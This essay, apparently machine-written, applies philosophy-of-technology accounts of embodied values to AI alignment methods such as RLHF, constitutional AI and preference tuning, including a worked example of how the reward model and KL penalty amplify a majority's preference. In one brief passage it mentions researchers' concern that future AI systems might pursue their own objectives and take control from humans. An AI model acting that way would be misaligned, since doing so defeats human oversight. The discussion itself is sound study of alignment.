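# Embedded Values in Technology and AI Alignment Techniques: What the Philosophy of Technology Says and Where It Fits

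## What are alignment techniques, and why would a philosophy of technology apply to them?

Alignment techniques are methods for making an artificial intelligence (AI) system behave as a person or group wants, or as a written standard requires. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these methods to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, carries out tasks and declines some requests. The philosophy of technology is an older field concerned with how tools, machines and infrastructure affect the people who live with them. Many of its practitioners hold that a design can carry moral and political values.

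The philosophy of technology is relevant to alignment because an AI assistant that answers a question about abortion, or refuses to help with a weapon, acts on a standard that results from decisions about data, raters and rules. But most of the philosophical theories grew out of cases such as bridges, door closers and seat belts, whose makers specified them part by part. A language model acquires its behaviour from data, so it is not obvious that the theories apply to it.

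### How developers make an assistant

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. The parameters start out random. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers then train the model on large collections of text, a stage called pretraining, to obtain a base model that is generally not yet suited to practical use. During training, the model predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the word that actually follows more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next word at every position.

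A base model only completes text. If a user sends it a request, it may well produce another request, since requests often follow one another on web forums. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that base models also reproduce the patterns of their training text indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to predict good responses to requests in example conversations. The objective is still to predict the next word, but people have now chosen or written the text to show how an assistant ought to behave. These examples do little to teach the model which of two passable responses is better, so developers also use preference tuning, which is further training on judgements that compare responses.

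*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that others have since followed or varied. The team, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings.

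A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number estimating how much the raters would like that answer. It stands in for the raters, who could never read everything the assistant generates in training. In the last step, the assistant answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, then made high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

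The procedure worked well by the team's own measure, which was mostly the contractors' judgement. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they are still a narrow group. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, though it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of specific people, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with any broader notion of "human values".

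Later methods change different parts of the recipe. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization trains the assistant on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that they had trained a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Instead, a model made the judgements, guided by a short list of written principles called the "constitution". In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list with a longer document that explains the reasons behind the principles. Claude models use this document to write training conversations and to rank possible responses. Anthropic still uses human raters, and it lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers in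 the September 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

At every stage, people make decisions that an outsider might contest, such as which text to train on, who writes the examples, who passes the screening test, and which principles to include. Any effect these decisions had on the finished assistant is spread across its parameters, not stored as rules that one could look up.

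### What "aligned" may refer to

Developers who say that an assistant is aligned still have to say what it is aligned with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, distinguishes six answers and finds some problem with each.

| Target of alignment | The system does... | Gabriel's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what I tell it to do | Literal obedience can be a disaster, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold |
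| Expressed intentions | what I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | what my behaviour shows I prefer | People choose things that harm them, want to control how others live, and lower their hopes to fit bad circumstances |
| Informed preferences | what I would want if I were rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences I actually have, and a well-informed person can still want bad things |
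| Interests | what is objectively best for me | My interest may conflict with other people's claims and rights |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Someone has to choose the values |

Gabriel favours the last, in the form of principles that leave room for a person's own direction within limits. He sees the task as finding a fair way to choose principles for people who will go on disagreeing, which he thinks does not require first discovering the true morality. In a summary for DeepMind, Gabriel (2020) suggests some ways to do this: looking for principles that the world's moral traditions already share, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or combining their views through voting and deliberation.

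In practice, alignment techniques mix these targets. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that acts on its user's intentions, but they trained it on the preferences of 40 contractors, who for the most part had not written the prompts and could only guess what the customer behind each one wanted. This reliance on preferences is common, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), even though many researchers now agree that preferences are not a sufficient guide because they can be underspecified, misinformed or harmful.

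Researchers also differ over what they are trying to align. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find three conceptions in the machine learning literature. Some researchers want a model's measurable behaviour to match what its developers intend. Others study a deployed system among the people it affects and judge it by a social standard such as truthfulness or equality. Still others worry about future systems that pursue their own objectives and take control away from humans. These aims can conflict. A model that invents fewer facts is a better tool and spreads less misinformation, but a researcher who fears a takeover may object that it is also a more competent adversary. Philosophers of technology have had most to say about the second conception.

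### The neutrality thesis and its opponents

According to the neutrality thesis, technologies carry no values, and only their users and makers do. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, gives the example of a knife, which can be used to murder an innocent person or to peel an apple for a starving one. On this view, moral judgement applies to the person using the knife. Andrew Feenberg, in *A neutralidade da tecnologia*, describes the same idea as indifference to ends. Efficiency is the only norm that applies to a technology as such, and its connection with the values that direct its use is accidental. Joseph Pitt (2014) defends the thesis by arguing that if artifacts had values, someone should be able to identify them by observation, and nobody can.

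Most philosophers of technology now reject the thesis and hold that design carries values too, because the way a thing works favours some actions and ways of life over others before anyone uses it. Miller reports this consensus but notes, as a weakness, that it is often unclear whether talk of values "in" a technology is figurative or a factual claim that could be false. This worry applies with some force to language models, since people speak so freely of a model's "values". Philosophers have proposed explicit conditions for when an artifact embodies a value, partly to address this worry.

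Opponents of neutrality belong to different schools. The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that machines and structures can embody specific forms of power and authority, either because a particular design settles a dispute within a community or because a technology seems to need a certain kind of authority to run it.

Feenberg, whose *Critical Theory of Technology* appeared in 1991, asks whose social interests are built into standards that engineers treat as purely technical, and how the people who live with a technology can challenge those standards. He follows the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who said that the traditional notion of technology's neutrality could no longer be maintained, although Feenberg thinks Marcuse rejected neutrality less categorically than this suggests.

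Other authors look at small, everyday devices. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich (1992) used the term "script" for the roles and actions a design prescribes to its users. In the same year, Bruno Latour used "delegation" for handing a task or a moral demand over to a thing, as when an alarm sounds until the driver fastens the seat belt. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek used "mediation" for the way technologies shape what people perceive and do, and so play a part in their moral decisions. An ultrasound scan, for example, gives expectant parents a choice to make.

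Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed since the early 1990s, is a method for designers to find out what matters to everyone a product will affect and work it into the technical requirements. The writer Evgeny Morozov is more suspicious of designers. In *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), he asked whether people who offer a technical solution have first recast a social or political conflict as a technical problem, a habit he criticized as "solutionism."

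### From bridges to assistants

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, connect this literature directly to alignment. They start from Winner's best-known example, the low bridges in Robert Moses's designs for New York, which in Winner's telling hindered public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to more affluent public spaces. Other scholars have since disputed this history. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that any technology of scale makes some outcomes more likely and others less, and in that sense is not neutral. Designers therefore bear some responsibility for the result, and need methods such as value sensitive design to check their work against more than their own moral beliefs.

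Making some outcomes more likely is a modest kind of non-neutrality. A defender of the neutrality thesis can grant that knives make stabbings easier and still insist that the only values involved are the stabber's. Showing that a technology itself carries a value requires a further argument.

Gabriel and Ghazavi think AI is in many ways not special, since biased algorithms raise familiar worries about injustice. But unlike a hammer, an AI system can respond to its surroundings, in so many ways that its behaviour sometimes surprises its designers. They conclude that designers can load a richer set of values into it. For a car, we can ask only whether its makers designed it with concern for its users, but for an AI system we can also ask whether the system itself shows care across a wide range of circumstances. They add that alignment research has concentrated on one person directing one agent,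 whereas a technology that affects many people needs principles that those people would widely endorse. They call alignment with such principles social value alignment.

Their chapter builds on a claim in Gabriel's earlier paper that the technical and normative parts of alignment are interrelated. The technical part is how to make a system act reliably on a given set of values, and the normative part is which values to give it. Gabriel uses the term "simple thesis" for the contrasting view that one could finish the technical work first and load any values later. That view amounts to the neutrality thesis applied to alignment techniques instead of knives.

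Gabriel has two reasons to doubt that technical work on alignment can be separated from the choice of values. First, reinforcement learning drives a system to maximise a number, so it fits well with moral theories that tell people to maximise some good, above all utilitarianism. Rights, however, forbid certain acts against a person no matter how large the total benefit, and Gabriel suspects that it may be difficult to guarantee respect for them in a system that optimises. If so, the choice of method already narrows the choice of values. Second, when systems learn from human examples or feedback instead of a stated objective, someone must still decide whose conduct or judgement they learn from, and a record of what people choose cannot by itself establish what they ought to choose.

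Gabriel made the point about optimisation tentatively, two years before InstructGPT, and later practice has complicated it. He noted that the ability to weigh reasons was well beyond most systems of the time. Anthropic's 2026 constitution consists largely of reasons, and it also contains "hard constraints", a few things that Claude should never do. These look a good deal like the side-constraints Gabriel had in mind. It is unclear whether training can make them hold, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the document. Gabriel's point about whose judgement counts still applies, since somebody had to choose the forty contractors whose judgements were used to train InstructGPT.

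We can therefore ask three questions about each tradition. What would someone who accepts it expect to find in alignment techniques, precisely enough that a measurement or an experiment could prove it wrong? What would a developer who accepts it do differently? And does it still hold for a learned system, whose makers train its behaviour rather than write it out? There are arguments on both sides of the last question. In a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher wrote that technology would cease to be neutral if it developed preferences and values of its own and acted on them, and he judged that it was almost there. That would make learned systems the best case against neutrality. But many of the classic accounts trace an artifact's values to what a designer specified, whereas the designers of an assistant specify the data and the training signal and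 have to test the result to find out what they have made.

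## When does an artifact embody a value?

To judge whether a trained assistant carries values, it helps to know what it takes for any artifact to carry one. Philosophers have tested their proposed conditions mostly on simple objects such as knives, dikes and rifles, and they disagree about whether an artifact's value depends on what its makers wanted or on what it enables people to do.

### Pitt's challenge and the replies to it

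Pitt, who defends the neutrality thesis, defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. On this definition only people can have values, since a bridge cannot endorse anything. He also demands observable evidence that artifacts contain values, and imagines asking an opponent to point to the value in the blueprint of an overpass. The opponent can point to the number that gives the clearance, but the blueprint is full of numbers, including the depth of the roadbed, and nothing singles out one of them as a human value. Pitt also asks how much the values in the finished overpass weigh, since all he sees there is stone and pavement.

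Pitt also asks whose values an artifact would embody. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football stadium as a sign of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career. Pitt does allow that values enter engineering through trade-offs. In Miller's example, engineers deciding whether a cheaper method of casting a concrete ceiling is safe enough have to weigh cost against safety, and the ceiling reflects how they weighed them. But Pitt considers it trivial to call technology value-laden on these grounds, because every human decision involves some weighing of this kind.

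Pitt can accept that a bomb, like a knife, makes a moral difference. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) recounts an example from the philosophers Peterson and Spahn in which a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, trying to set off an atomic bomb. If the suitcase contains the bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nobody is hurt. The bomb changes our moral assessment of what happened, but it does not follow that the bomb embodies a value.

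Miller objects that Pitt's definition settles the question in advance, and prefers to define a value as any basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. Miller also denies that a value must be noticeable to be present. High bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from lying down, but many passers-by never realise that this is what the bars are for. Investigators can still work it out using Miller's test, the Values-Principle. Under this test, an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

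Miller's gravest example comes from Katz's study of the furnaces in Nazi death camps. They had more chambers than ordinary cremation furnaces, which made cremation faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different bodies separate, since nobody was going to bury them. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for this combination. But the test gives only a sufficient condition, and Miller says it misses some cases where a value seems to be present. One is a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. No feature of the camera existed to exclude anyone. Miller suggests that the failure may instead reflect the makers' tacit judgement about whose needs mattered, but this inference is weaker because it infers an unrecorded attitude from an effect.

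Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that objects last. The designers of the New York subway could have made it accessible to people with disabilities, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it. The original decision still constrains people who would never have made it. This is a good reason to care about values in infrastructure, but it carries less weight for products that developers replace every few months, as they now do with AI assistants.

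Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, also rejects neutrality, but thinks Miller's arguments fail to undermine Pitt's demand for evidence. A value that is hard to notice may still be identifiable. Someone who cannot program could not tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might. Heyndels thinks the real error is to treat an artifact as a mere physical object. A list of a hammer's physical properties leaves out what the hammer is for, so we cannot tell from it whether the hammer is a bad one. Engineers routinely describe artifacts by their functions, and biologists identify the heart's function empirically.

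This seems to be the better reply to Pitt. It lets his opponent accept his demand for evidence and point to what the overpass is for. But it raises the question of who or what determines an artifact's function. Heyndels allows for functions that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity, and survive partly for that reason, without any member of the tribe realising it. On this view, a harmful function that nobody intended can also make a technology value-laden.

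### The conditions of van de Poel and Kroes

An older objection to the whole discussion is that only agents and their acts can be judged morally. Kroes and Verbeek observe in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* that this is the traditional view in ethics. On this view, it is a mistake to call a gun either bad or neutral. Some philosophers respond by treating artifacts as agents of a sort. A less drastic response is to argue that artifacts are never merely material, because people make them for a purpose.

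Kroes and van de Poel (2014) take this second course in *Can technology embody values?* They start from the idea that if a thing is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it favourably, for instance by using, protecting or admiring it. These reasons have to come from the thing itself. If I promise to give you a vase tomorrow, I have a reason to keep it safe tonight, but that reason comes from my promise and doesn't show that the vase is valuable. Philosophers call the difficulty of excluding such reasons the "wrong kind of reasons" problem.

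Kroes and van de Poel then ask what kind of value an artifact could have. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is useful for getting something else. Its value is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing's own properties, and extrinsic if it also depends on relations to other things or people. Kroes and van de Poel doubt that instrumental value is really value, because a knife's usefulness for cutting gives nobody a reason to cut. They also think an artifact cannot have intrinsic final value as an artifact, because its function depends on human intentions as well as its physical structure.

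That leaves extrinsic final value. A wedding ring, for example, may be precious for its own sake because it was one's mother's. But the ring's value has nothing to do with how a jeweller designed it, so Kroes and van de Poel count only value that arises from an artifact's designed properties. In their account, an artifact embodies a value V when:

- its designers made it for V;
- its use, in appropriate circumstances, is conducive to V; and
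- its use is conducive to V because its designers made it for V.

An artifact that promotes a value only by accident does not embody it, because the account requires a connection between design and effect. Van de Poel has since illustrated the account with several cases. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers build it to protect people from floods and it does protect them. A bread knife can be used to kill, but it does not embody killing because its makers designed it for cutting bread. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being because it fails to improve the patient's well-being, even though its designers intended it to.

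The hardest case is a recommender system, a program that chooses which videos or articles to show someone next. Its makers designed it to serve their customers, but it systematically contributes to filter bubbles, in which people see mostly what they already agree with. Because nobody intended this, Van de Poel's account implies that the system does not embody disrespect or untruth. He concedes that this might seem mistaken. He replies that makers keep redesigning their products, and that once a harm occurs systematically, they can no longer excuse it as unintended and are obliged to design against it. If the harm continues, we may say that the system fails to embody certain positive values, but not that it embodies the corresponding disvalues.

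Van de Poel's answer, that the recommender fails to embody truth, is probably not enough. A recommender that showed videos at random, or one that never worked, would also fail to embody truth. Critics of filter bubbles object that the system reliably pushes people in a bad direction, which this answer leaves out. The answer is useful for thinking about the makers, whose responsibility grows as they learn what their product does, but the original question was about the product.

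### Intended, embodied and realized value

The cases depend on a distinction between three kinds of value. The intended value is what the designers aim at. The embodied value is what they aim at and the artifact also delivers in proper use. The realized value is what happens in practice, including misuse and accidents. Van de Poel thinks that only embodied value belongs to the artifact, and the wrong kind of reasons problem explains why. Reasons based on intended value come from the designers' minds, and those based on realized value may come from a careless user or bad luck. We cannot conclude from one fatal accident that a self-driving car is unsafe, because the circumstances may have been exceptional.

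When the realized value is not what the designers wanted, the distinction also helps to locate the fault. Van de Poel describes three feedback loops:

- If the artifact embodies the intended value but people do not realize it, a change in how they use the artifact may be enough.
- If the artifact does not embody the intended value, a change in use will not help, and someone has to redesign it.
- If the trouble is a consequence that nobody foresaw, the designers may have to revise their aims. When an AI system turns out to discriminate, for example, they may need to add fairness to the values they design for.

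Design therefore continues after release, and users and operators, as well as engineers, may take part in it. Van de Poel thinks this matters most for AI systems, which can adapt and so lose values they once embodied.

The same three questions apply to an assistant: whether its developer intended it to be honest, for example by writing honesty into a constitution, whether it answers honestly when people use it as the developer expects, and whether its answers leave those people better informed. Evidence on one question does not settle the others, so a published constitution shows only what its writers intended.

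### Affordances instead of intentions

Michael Klenk argues that it is a mistake to make an artifact's value depend on its designers' intentions, and Tollon agrees. One problem is that we cannot observe intentions, and the finished object is a poor guide to them because many intentions could explain the same choice. A designer may use wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Design documents sometimes help. Miller mentions a computer-game environment for teaching girls to program, whose documents name autonomy and gender equity as guiding values.

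Even when intentions are documented, we still have to decide whose intentions count. Suppose a second manufacturer copies a product exactly, but for a different purpose, and documents that purpose just as carefully. The original and the copy are physically identical, yet on van de Poel and Kroes's account they may embody different values. A similar difficulty arises within a single project if members of the design team disagree.

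Klenk's other objection is that if designers' intentions fix an artifact's value when they create it, the only later change possible is for the artifact to lose that value by ceasing to work. But people often put things to new uses, such as listening to religious sermons on portable cassette players or rebuilding ordinary cars as low-riders. These uses change the object's significance, though the original designers' intentions stay the same.

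Van de Poel can answer part of this. He regards an artifact as a physical object together with a use plan, which describes how to use the object to achieve its purpose. Someone who devises a new plan and communicates it to others has redesigned the artifact, even if its physical structure stays the same, and the artifact may then embody a new value. This accounts for the sermons, but it means that two physically identical cassette players can embody different values, which is much the same result Klenk found unacceptable in the copied product case.

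Klenk's own account relies on affordances rather than intentions. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A ledge at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is different for a child and an adult, so the affordance depends on the user as well as the ledge. According to Klenk, an artifact embodies a positive value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that we have reason to welcome, and a negative value if we have reason to oppose that ability. An AK-47 rifle makes it easy to kill, which we have reason to oppose. On this account, the rifle is morally bad even if nobody ever fires it, whereas Pitt would say that only the shooting is bad.

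This avoids both of Klenk's problems. We can find out what an object enables by studying the object and its users, without knowing what anyone intended. And its value can change when the users, the circumstances or the relevant values change.

Van de Poel objects that the account implies that almost every artifact embodies values. A bread knife enables people to kill, so if intention is irrelevant, the knife embodies killing, and so does almost anything else that someone could misuse. Klenk had already considered an extreme case, taken from a comic film in which a murder with a spoon takes many years. He replies that affordances differ in degree, depending on how many people gain the ability, how likely they are to succeed if they try, and how normal the circumstances are. Under normal circumstances a spoon is almost useless for killing, so it has little or no negative value.

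The bread knife is a harder case, because most adults could kill someone with one in an ordinary kitchen. Klenk therefore seems to have to accept that it embodies some disvalue, though much less than a rifle does. This is absurd only if embodiment is all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, a small disvalue alongside the larger good of feeding people seems tolerable. The word "normal" is the greater weakness, because Klenk admits there is little hope of defining it without relying on values and leaves it to a tacit understanding that depends on practical interests. Two evaluators with different interests could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about what the artifact embodies.

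Tollon adds that people do not experience all affordances alike. A glass of water affords drinking to anyone, but it attracts someone who is thirsty. He calls an affordance "meaningful" when it connects with a person's concerns and values, as when a forest path that is simply a way out for one walker is the way home for another. He also grades affordances by their force, from inviting to demanding, according to how strongly a design acts on shared human psychology. One of his examples is a change to pension schemes in the United Kingdom, where participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37% after employers switched from asking workers to opt in to enrolling them unless they opted out.

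The pension example exposes a gap in Klenk's account. Workers could join or stay out under both arrangements, so changing the default gave them no new ability. The schemes are much the same if we look only at abilities, but they had very different effects. A measure of force distinguishes them. This is relevant to AI assistants because users are normally free to ask for an alternative to the assistant's usual answer, but many will not.

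Tollon's comparison of two guns is less convincing. He calls the AK-47 more demanding than a handgun because its designers made it as lethal as possible, whereas one might argue that a small handgun is only for self-defence. This relies on the designers' purposes, which the affordance account was meant to do without. Comparing how people behave when they have each weapon would be more consistent with that account.

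### One recommender system under each account

The recommender system shows the differences between the accounts more clearly than the dike does, because its makers never intended the harm. The table lists whether the system embodies a disvalue on each account, assuming that it systematically contributes to filter bubbles. Van de Poel's entry is his own verdict on this case, and the other entries are inferred from each philosopher's stated conditions.

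| Account | Does the system embody a disvalue? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pitt | No. Only the people who make, run and use it have values | What those people endorse; nothing in the system could count |
| Miller | Not by the Values-Principle, if its features also serve to predict what people like; but that test does not rule it out | The reasons for each feature, and whether any feature has no other justification |
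| Heyndels | It can, if contributing to filter bubbles is one of its functions, even an unintended one | What the system contributes to, and why it stays in use |
| Kroes and van de Poel | No. It fails to embody positive values such as truth | Records of what the designers intended, and the results of proper use |
| Klenk | Yes, if in normal circumstances it enables something we have reason to oppose | What it enables, for how many people and how easily |
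| Tollon | Yes, on the same condition, and more so the harder it pushes | How far it changes what people choose when they remain free to choose otherwise |

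## Do the design choices in preference tuning settle political disputes?

Winner's 1980 essay offers another way to judge a design like the recommender system, by asking whether it has decided a matter on which a community's members have opposing interests.

Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, along with what people do within them. He describes two ways an artifact can be political. In the first, its invention, design or arrangement "becomes a way of settling an issue" in a community's affairs. The designers could have built it differently, which might have benefited other people.

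### Winner's cases

The most famous case concerns Robert Moses, who oversaw the building of parks, roads and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. About two hundred low overpasses cross Long Island's parkways. Some have only nine feet of clearance at the curb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Following Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses had chosen the height to keep buses off the parkways. This limited access to his park at Jones Beach for poor and black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport.

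In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. He wanted to break the union of skilled moulders who had organised the plant, and unskilled workers could run the machines. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory gave them up after three years, by which time the union was gone.

The mechanical tomato harvester is different because nobody planned its political effects. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s, and it saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton. But each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Two scholars who studied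 the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner still counts the harvester as political, because agricultural research at public universities had favoured large growers for decades. He makes a similar point about buses and buildings that shut out disabled people, mostly through neglect.

The harvester is the best analogy for preference tuning, because an engineer who sets a training parameter is usually trying to make the assistant work better and has no political purpose in mind.

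### The trouble with the bridges

The bridge story is probably wrong. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the claim about Moses's motive to two interviews in Caro's book, one of them with a planner who had measured the bridges and drawn his own conclusion. Park authorities across the United States already barred buses and other commercial vehicles from parkways, so Moses could hardly have let them in. People could also reach the beaches by ordinary roads. Joerges still called Moses, who had vetoed a rail branch to Jones Beach, "an undemocratic scoundrel all right".

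Woolgar and Cooper (1999) replied to Winner with a bus timetable in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* According to a message on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, they joked about publishing the timetable alone as the "shortest definitive refutation ever published". But in the paper they treated Winner's story as an urban legend that no evidence can finally confirm or debunk, arguing that artifacts are always open to another interpretation.

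Joerges answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) that his argument had never depended on Moses's intentions. He was warning teachers to handle parables with care, and he doubted that Winner's claim held for any artifact, including these bridges. In his view, an artifact's power comes from people with the authority to speak for it and decide who may use it.

Later evidence is more mixed than Joerges's account, but it does not confirm the story about Moses's overpasses. An article in City Journal reports that a bus company advertised daily services from Flushing to Jones Beach in 1937. It also reports that the historian Thomas Campanella found that Moses's overpasses were lower than those on comparable parkways in Westchester County, which is suggestive but does not prove a motive. Neff (2025) writes in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* that historians largely discount the motive, and argues that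 a political analysis of technology does not need it.

The bridges take up only three paragraphs of Winner's essay, as James (2015) pointed out, and the other cases do not depend on Caro. Woolgar and Cooper seem to me too quick to give up on evidence, since a bus timetable does count against the claim that buses could not reach Jones Beach. Joerges's point about rules is more damaging, because if a rule already kept buses off the parkways, higher bridges would have changed nothing. This suggests testing for Winner's first sense by changing the design, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the outcome changes for the people with a stake in it. The bridges probably fail this test, but the harvester probably passes, since Winner reports that adding electronic sorters changed its effects on the balance of wealth and power in Californian agriculture.

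### Who judges, and on what instructions

We can apply the same test to each choice that a developer makes in preference tuning. The first is whom to ask. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who compare answers:

- They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider.
- They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes.
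- They may have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even when it disagrees.

Annotators can extend the designers' judgement or represent the public, and these roles call for different people. The InstructGPT team at OpenAI wanted annotators who agreed with its researchers, and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off in selection. A low score shows that someone is bad at the job if the job is to extend the designers' judgement, but if annotators represent the public, the cut-off excludes people for disagreeing. Anthropic's early work on RLHF, by contrast, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The choice of role settles whether a company or some wider public decides what counts as harm. Coyne warns that a developer who presents annotators as independent while keeping control of the process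 can appear to shift responsibility onto them.

Written instructions leave annotators a lot to decide. OpenAI asked its annotators to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that an annotator could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the standards of the community. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) adds that principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" do not specify how to weigh them against each other in borderline cases, so every comparison involves interpretation.

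Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how much discretion annotators have when choosing between answers. In their example, a user feels tired and cannot concentrate. One answer lists possible causes, including a brain tumour, another recommends seeing a doctor, and a third offers reassurance. An annotator's choice depends on whether they put accuracy, referral to experts or keeping the user calm first.

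The team used two public datasets in which people compared pairs of answers, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair better followed each of 21 principles from a project on collectively written constitutions. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs, so the annotator had to rank them. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, human annotators still chose the other answer in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

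Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because neither dataset came with this list of principles and GPT-4o's reading of a principle is also an interpretation. The percentages measure how far the annotators depart from one model's application of one list. Conflicts between principles are better evidence of discretion, because even a careful reading of the principles would not settle which should take priority. On a question about drugs or protest, an annotator who usually puts helpfulness first and one who usually puts safety first are taking opposite sides in a familiar political argument.

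### Two answers at a time

Most annotators see two answers and pick the better one. This is quick, but it records no reasons, so a developer cannot tell whether someone rejected an answer for being false or for being rude. Buyl and colleagues note that preference datasets seldom let annotators say that neither answer is better.

Raters can also only choose between the answers they are shown. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, imagines raters who consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that its agenda is complicated and fits neither description. If raters see only the first two, none of them can vote for the third. The reward model can still learn from other prompts to favour balanced answers, but the decision about what to show has then had an effect that no rater chose. Whoever writes or samples the answers therefore has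 some power over the result, like a committee chair who sets the agenda.

### A split of 60 to 40

The next decision is how to combine judgements that disagree. Most reward models use a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden quality, *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

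Suppose that raters compare two answers to a contested question, and 60% prefer answer A. The fitted model gives A a 0.6 probability of being preferred, so the gap between the two rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The formula treats the split as noise around a real difference in quality. The gap is the same whether each rater chooses A six times in ten or the raters form two fixed camps, with 60% always choosing A and 40% never choosing it.

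The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model from which this stage started. Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the trained assistant's, and β the weight of the penalty. The training aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. It follows that

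π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

If the reference model was equally likely to give A or B, the odds of A over B are now exp(0.405/β), or 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the assistant gives A 60% of the time, just as the raters voted. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, so it gives A about 98% of the time. The same calculation for closer votes gives the share of answers that go to the majority's choice:

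| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |

Every row uses the same judgements, so the choice of β passes the test that the bridges fail. Engineers adjust β without consulting the raters. They do it to get good answers while keeping the model from degenerating into text that merely scores well. That is a sensible technical reason, as saving five dollars a ton was, but the value they choose also determines whether the minority's answer survives.

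The reference model also affects the result. If it was nine times as likely to give B as A, the assistant gives A only about 14% of the time at β = 1, even though most raters preferred A. At β = 0.1, the assistant gives A about 87% of the time.

The example is much simpler than a real case, where an assistant can phrase an answer in many ways, including ways that present both sides. The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits the votes exactly, without being influenced by votes on other prompts, and that training reaches the optimum. The scale of the reward varies between projects, so 0.1 has no fixed meaning outside the example. The formula cannot predict which way a particular assistant leans, so that has to be measured.

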